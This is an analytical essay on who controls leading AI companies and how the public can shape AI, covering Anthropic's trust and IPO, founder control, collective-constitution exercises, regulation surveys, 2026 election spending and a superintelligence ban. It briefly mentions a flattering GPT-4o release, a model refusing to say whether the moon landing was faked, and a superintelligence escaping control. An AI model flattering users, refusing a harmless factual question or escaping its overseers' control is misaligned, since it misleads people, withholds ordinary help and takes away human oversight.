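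The trustees' own position is less secure. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms the company hadn't published. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* calls this a "kill switch" that would let a large enough majority of investors fire the guardians, and argues that the danger of harmful guardians can explain why Anthropic wanted one. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares for this sort of limited vote.

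The founders need the employees' support, which restrains them. Many people joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and executives who wanted to remove the trustees in order to release a dangerous model would have to persuade them. But employees also own ordinary shares. If a delay cut the share price by a third, an employee with $6 million in stock would lose $2 million, and could vote to overrule the trustees whose directors had caused the delay. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in 2023, and nearly all of them sided with the chief executive.

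### The share sale and the pledges

Investors accepted these terms readily. Anthropic's shares went on sale on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, above the company's target range of $70 to $78. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares and the founders sold more than 23 million of their own for about $1.9 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day.

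A high share price doesn't prove that investors support Anthropic's mission. They may expect the company to give up profits for it only rarely, or believe that a reputation for safety will bring in customers. Their reaction to a costly decision would be better evidence, and the share price will now show it within minutes.

Staff will also be watching the share price. Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell most of their shares, and the founders up to a year, according to The Tech Portal. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of theirs on the first day. So for some months, the people who could overrule the trust will have much of their wealth in shares whose price a cautious decision might lower.

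Anthropic has also promised at least 5 percent of its stock, worth about $65 billion at the first day's closing price, to a fund for the public benefit. OpenAI's Foundation received about five times that percentage of its company. The Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their wealth would add about $120 billion if their shares were still worth the offer price. Neither the fund nor the pledge gives the public any control over what Anthropic builds, and a fund that holds Anthropic's shares becomes richer when the company makes more money, whatever it sells.

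### Founder control at Google and Meta

Founders also control two of Anthropic's largest rivals. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, though they own little more than a tenth of it. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes at Meta. Neither company is a public benefit corporation, so their directors have no duty to balance profit against the interests of everyone else.

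In practice, the difference from an ordinary company is smaller than it sounds. A founder with most of the votes can be as cautious as he likes because nobody can vote him out, and an ordinary company can usually defend caution as good for its reputation. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg can decide alone, while Anthropic's founders need four people to agree and face a trust that can fill at least three board seats. But Anthropic's founders could still choose profit over the mission for years without clearly breaking the law.

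Protecting a company's leaders from shareholders doesn't always help the public, as Meta's case shows. At Meta's annual meetings, activist shareholders tried for years to raise concerns about children's safety, and the company resisted. Some investors wanted more protection for children than the founder was willing to give, and his votes allowed him to ignore them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, The Straits Times reports.

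Google DeepMind has no voting shares of its own. Its leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's management can overrule DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, on safety.

### Who can refuse

| Who | What they can do | What refusing would cost them | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Stop a model's release | Nothing directly, but the Foundation's shares could fall | Its chair sees what the company's directors see |
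| Anthropic's trustees | Replace three directors, and a fourth with consent | No money, but others could overrule them | Advance notice of some board decisions |
| Anthropic's founders | Decide most shareholder votes and run the company | Part of a stake worth about $23 billion each | Nearly everything |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | Decide shareholder votes and run the company | Part of a much larger stake | Nearly everything |
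| A shareholder with $2 million in Anthropic | Ask a court to review the board's balancing | Legal fees | Mostly what the company publishes |
| Two state attorneys general, for OpenAI only | Enforce the 2025 conditions | Time, money and perhaps political support | Notices from OpenAI and whatever they can investigate |

The people who know most about a model stand to gain the most money from its release, while those who could refuse to release it without losing money depend on the company for information. OpenAI's safety committee comes closest to combining independence with knowledge, because its chair can attend the company's board meetings. But he sees only what executives choose to bring to the board. According to former board member Helen Toner, they didn't tell the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

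Defenders of founder control say its purpose is to free the company from shareholder control. If a company delayed a model and a rival overtook it, the share price would fall, and investors with enough votes could replace the directors with people who would release the model. Control by ordinary shareholders also wouldn't give the public a say, since most people affected by AI own few shares or none. They argue that the public therefore loses nothing when founders hold the votes instead of investors, and gains if the founders are more careful.

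The founders' small stakes and their pledges to give away much of their wealth are a good argument for keeping control away from short-term investors, but a weaker one for giving it to founders. If a decision cost Anthropic $10 billion, Amodei, who owns 2 percent of the company, would lose $200 million. If he keeps his promise to give away 80 percent of his wealth, only $40 million of that would come out of what he would have kept. He can therefore afford to give up a great deal of the company's profit for safety, but he can also afford to spend $10 billion on reaching AGI first, or on a project that appeals mainly to him and his colleagues. Small stakes and generous pledges reduce the influence of money on the founders' decisions, but they don't give anyone else more influence over those decisions.

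The trust can't fully make up for this. Its trustees choose one another, and to appoint the most important director they need the approval of a committee that the founders will probably control. Members of the public who think Anthropic is moving too fast can write to the trustees, but can't vote for them, remove them or sue them. Among the people with formal power over these companies, only the two attorneys general answer to voters, and Anthropic didn't need their consent because it was never a charity.

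## How the public can influence the purpose of AI

The public can influence AI by giving their views when a company asks for them, electing governments that regulate AI, campaigning for a ban, or paying through their taxes for AI that companies wouldn't build. But they can't vote out the people who control the leading AI companies. Whether this influence is enough depends on whether building AGI needs the public's consent.

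### The argument for consent

Vox reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked in 2023 how much permission AI developers need "before irrevocably changing society". The case for needing permission is that AGI would affect everyone, its effects may be irreversible, and people can't opt out.

The first premise is too weak, because being affected by a decision doesn't usually give someone a vote on it. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice will change all their lives, but they don't get a vote on whom she marries. Similarly, someone can open a restaurant without asking the owner of the one next door, even if it ruins his business. But she can't store explosives in her restaurant without permission, because that would endanger the neighbours. The argument for consent is therefore strongest if AGI could kill people, as several developers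 say it could. It is weaker if AGI only competes with people for work, although AGI, unlike a restaurant, could threaten most of the world's jobs at once.

Whether a developer can reverse a release also depends on what it releases. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, so that release didn't need a public vote. A superintelligence that escaped control might be impossible to withdraw. Defenders of fast development reply that waiting is irreversible too, because a cure can't help people who have already died. This is a good reason not to assume that public consent means delay, but it doesn't show that developers should make the choice, because the public would bear the losses either way.

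The public doesn't necessarily consent to AI development by buying and using AI, though some people think it does. A customer may pay for AI without wanting companies to build it so quickly, like the translator who used it to keep up with her competitors. Customers also can't accept a risk on other people's behalf. About 85 percent of the world's people don't use ChatGPT in a given week, and they would share the danger.

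Vox argues that the printing press and the telegraph, which nobody voted on, are poor precedents for AI, because consulting millions of people was hardly possible before mass communication and neither invention could have wiped out humanity. Governments have also made rules for a dangerous technology before anyone used it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned countries from stationing nuclear weapons in space. The precedent is imperfect because neither superpower badly wanted such weapons, whereas governments and companies badly want advanced AI.

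The most serious objection to letting the public decide is that majorities can block things that would have helped them. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 percent against opening a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf. Austria later built a coal-fired power station nearby, and coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so the voters may well have chosen the more dangerous option. But voters can later reverse a decision to reject a technology, which they can't do after approving one that kills them. How much this matters depends on how likely the disaster is and how many people would die during the delay.

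Nobody could get separate consent from eight billion people, and requiring it would let any one of them stop everyone else. A workable rule would need an institution that represents the people affected and can refuse consent. An American law wouldn't fully meet that standard, because Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population.

### What developers have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation, let members of the public write rules for an AI model. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

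Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, the researchers had 275 statements. They sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723.

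*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair. If a group of 700 people unanimously backed a rule and a group of 300 unanimously rejected it, the rule would win an ordinary vote but score 0 under this process. But a minority scattered across both groups would have no such protection.

Researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, the list of principles used in training. One used the public's list and the other used Anthropic's. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that about half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The public's model showed less social bias than Anthropic's on all nine dimensions tested and was about as good at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's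 model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

The exercise shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. But the exercise had less effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 Anthropic said it had taken one principle from it, on respecting disability rights, for the constitution of Claude 3. The current constitution is much longer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic's staff, several Claude models and outside reviewers, but doesn't mention a public vote.

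Participants also had no way to question the project itself. The invitation was to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The researchers removed suggestions that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, so they would presumably also have removed a proposal that Anthropic stop building more capable models.

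OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise, with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries who could all read English. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might disagree, and participants ranked four possible answers to each. The company then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time.

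That figure probably overstates public support for the Model Spec. The ranking model's rankings may have matched people's partly because OpenAI had previously trained it on human preference data. Participants also judged individual answers without reading the Spec, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether its final changes reflected what they meant.

The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants supported allowing erotica for adults, which OpenAI postponed, and more political content tailored to particular people, which it refused.

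OpenAI had a good reason for that refusal. Participants saw one conversation at a time, so they weren't asked to consider what would happen if someone used ChatGPT to send a different political message to each of ten million voters. People who had discussed that possibility might have agreed with the company. But OpenAI made the decision itself, and it says public input is less likely to change the Spec's highest-level rules.

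OpenAI has since studied why people prefer one answer to another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026), a dataset released in January 2026, pairs contested prompts with the values behind people's choices. Those values helped predict how people outside the sample would rank answers. This is a better way to listen to the public, but it still concerns only how a model should answer. OpenAI says collective alignment helps "keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but a survey seems unlikely to achieve that when the company is free to ignore the results.

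Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council to give AI constitutions more democratic support. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that some questions don't belong in a company's constitution. It reports that in March 2026 the US military was still using Claude to help identify targets in Iran, even though the government had banned it, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. The paper argues that whether AI should pick bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and the public.

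Ireland has shown how ordinary people can consider a major question. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens heard evidence on the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended ending it. Parliament then put the question to a referendum, which passed with 66 percent of the vote. The assembly could not change the law, but it could recommend either keeping or ending the ban. No AI developer has offered the public a comparable choice about building AGI.

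### What people want from the law

Government regulation can bind AI developers, unlike survey results. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested which kinds of regulation people prefer in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people to choose one proposal from each of nine pairs. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

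People chose proposals that favoured safety about 56 percent of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44 percent. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each. The least popular combination was innovation, company control and national rules, which Lundgren and Tallberg say roughly describes the current American approach. Yet American respondents also preferred safety and government authority.

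China's approach fits what people want better. Its government runs AI regulation, which respondents generally liked, but it also promotes rapid innovation and regulates nationally. Lundgren and Tallberg count both as departures from what people want. That holds for the seven countries together, but less clearly for the Chinese public, who preferred national rules and showed only a weak preference for safety, which could have been due to chance. Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise their government's approach.

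The experiment asked people to choose between goals without describing the trade-offs of either. "People's safety against AI harms" may have seemed more appealing because respondents weren't told it could mean a more expensive service or a later cure. About 39 percent of respondents also failed an attention check, although excluding them slightly strengthened the results.

Wealthy, highly educated respondents in professional or managerial jobs gave safety less weight relative to innovation than respondents with none of these advantages did. People with these advantages are also more likely to become legislators or to know one. A legislature could therefore give safety less weight than the public does, even if companies spent nothing on politics.

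American legislators don't always side with the industry. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Markup (2025) reports that supporters had already shortened the moratorium to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding. The vote left states free to pass their own AI laws, but Congress still had not passed a comprehensive one.

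Local governments can affect the pace of AI by refusing permission for data centres. In the November 2026 elections, 43 cities voted to restrict them, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A company can build somewhere else, but if enough places refused, developers would have to wait longer for computing power. That would be true even if voters cared more about electricity bills than superintelligence, as the voters in these cities may have.

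### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors spent heavily to influence who would write those laws. Leading the Future, a network of political groups, wants light national regulation. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, supports stricter oversight. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

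| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that its spending had more effect, because many of the candidates it backed were in safe seats and likely to win anyway.

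Bores, who led the effort to pass New York's AI safety law, lost his Democratic primary for Congress in June. The industry's money may have contributed, but Fortune (2026) reports that his opponent, Micah Lasher, was already expected to win and had $10 million in support from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had also co-sponsored the law, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). So even if Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, it did not replace him with an opponent of regulation.

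Spending against one candidate can also influence politicians who aren't in the race. The $8 million spent against Bores comes to about $15,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress. If it made even a few of them reluctant to sponsor an AI bill, it was cheap. But it could backfire. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, as saying members will fear voters much more than the industry's money.

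The results partly support his view. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, a state that usually elects Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) attributes many of these defeats to a national swing to the Democrats, so AI wasn't the only cause. The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

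Voters often couldn't tell what AI-funded political groups were spending money for. Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects such as jobs and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). By August, researchers had collected more than 175 advertisements from AI-funded groups, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that most of them didn't discuss AI as a campaign issue. A voter persuaded by an advertisement about immigration hasn't endorsed anyone's AI policy. Leading the Future's network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed.

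Anthropic's spending deserves the same scrutiny. The company gave Public First $20 million early in the year, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic hadn't given more. By September, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put Anthropic's share at half of the $80 million the group said it had raised. Stricter rules are closer to what most Americans say they want, but those rules could also help Anthropic, because a large company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a new competitor can.

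The two networks also disagree less than their rivalry suggests. Both want some safeguards, and CNBC reports that they differ most over whether a single federal standard should replace state laws. Neither campaigned against building AGI, so voters who opposed building it had no well-funded AI group on their side.

Industry money may have more effect after an election than before it, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. A bill in Congress needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and the president's signature. A company that opposes the bill only has to stop it at one of these stages, and it doesn't need public support to do so.

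### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

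The accord can still help even though it is unenforceable. An auditor might find a problem that executives had missed, and a company that publicly broke its promise would embarrass itself and the president. But the accord covers how companies manage their work, not what they are trying to build. It also gives the public no role, so its value to outsiders depends heavily on who chooses the auditors and whether the auditors publish their findings.

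### Asking before building

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would give the public a say in whether superintelligence is built. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

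A ban on superintelligence would still allow today's chatbots and medical tools, which answers the complaint that its supporters want to stop all progress. But it would be hard to decide which AI development to prohibit, because a company could say it was only improving its coding agents, and those agents might go on to design a superintelligence. A law would therefore need a limit that inspectors could check in advance, such as a cap on the computing power used in training.

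The statement also doesn't define public buy-in. One government might take it to mean a vote in its own parliament, while another might want majorities in most of the world's countries. Measuring opinion is relatively easy, because a random sample of 1,000 people can estimate a country's view to within about 3 percentage points. It is harder to give people enough time and information to form a considered view, and hardest to make governments and companies follow the result.

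Signatures can't settle the question either, because people who oppose superintelligence are much more likely to sign. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 survey, 63 percent of American voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, which suggests that many people outside the campaign agree with it. They might change their minds if researchers found a reliable way to control such systems. The statement allows for this because its proposed ban can end.

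If only some countries adopted the ban, developers elsewhere could continue. Supporters therefore need both public support and a treaty with inspections. Critics can fairly say that needing a treaty makes the proposal unlikely to succeed soon, but that doesn't show that developers already have the public's consent.

### Paying for what the market neglects

Public money can produce useful AI projects that no company wants to fund, which a ban on harmful projects can't do. In an earlier example, a developer chose to build software for sales emails instead of a tool for spotting drug-resistant infections, because it could charge more for the email software. A government could pay for the infection tool directly and let health ministries use it for free.

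Switzerland has already built a public language model. In September 2025, the federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. About 40 percent of the data was in languages other than English, including Romansh, a Swiss national language with roughly 60,000 speakers. If one in ten speakers paid $20 a month for a Romansh chatbot, it would earn about $1.4 million a year, less than a sixth of what Anthropic receives from each of its largest customers.

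Commercial models can learn some Romansh too, because adding a language to a general model is fairly cheap. Apertus differs more in its openness. Its makers published the model, the training code and details of the data, so outsiders can examine what the model was trained on and adapt it without asking permission. A company has less reason to publish all this, because its competitors would benefit.

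Apertus is much less capable than the best commercial models, so many people will prefer those for most tasks. Judging by Anthropic's computing bills, closing the gap would cost billions of dollars a year, more than most countries would spend on a public model. Governments may get better value from specialized tools, or from data that everyone can use. AlphaFold, for example, learned from protein structures that publicly funded scientists had spent decades collecting.

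Public funding also doesn't guarantee that a project will serve the public. Taxpayers paid for the atomic bomb without knowing about it, and a government could use its own AI to watch its citizens. Voters need to know what a public project is for and be able to end it.

### What each route can change

| Route | How a model behaves | Pace of development | Sharing of gains | Whether to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
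| Public input run by a company | Yes, where the company agrees | No | No | No |
| National law | Yes | Yes, within the country | Yes, mainly through taxes | Yes, within the country |
| International treaty | Yes, if countries agree | Yes, if they can check on each other | Possibly | Yes, among its members |
| White House accord | Perhaps, through audits | Only if the companies choose | No | No |
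| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | Only if governments adopt it | No | Only if governments adopt it |
| Publicly funded AI | Yes, for its own models | No, and it may add to the race | Yes, through free access | It can start projects but not stop others |

The forms of public influence that are easiest for a company to offer have the least effect. A developer can survey the public in a few months and remain free to ignore the results. A law takes years to pass and faces organised opposition, but a company can't cancel it when a competitor gets ahead.

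These routes can also support each other. A citizens' assembly could tell legislators what members of the public want once they have heard the evidence, and building a public model could give regulators staff who know how to train one. Legislators would then depend less on AI companies for advice about how to regulate those companies.

Public consent matters most before a developer builds a system. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Congress elected in November 2026 will sit until January 2029, so unless OpenAI misses its target by most of a year, that Congress will decide whether to set conditions before the system is built.
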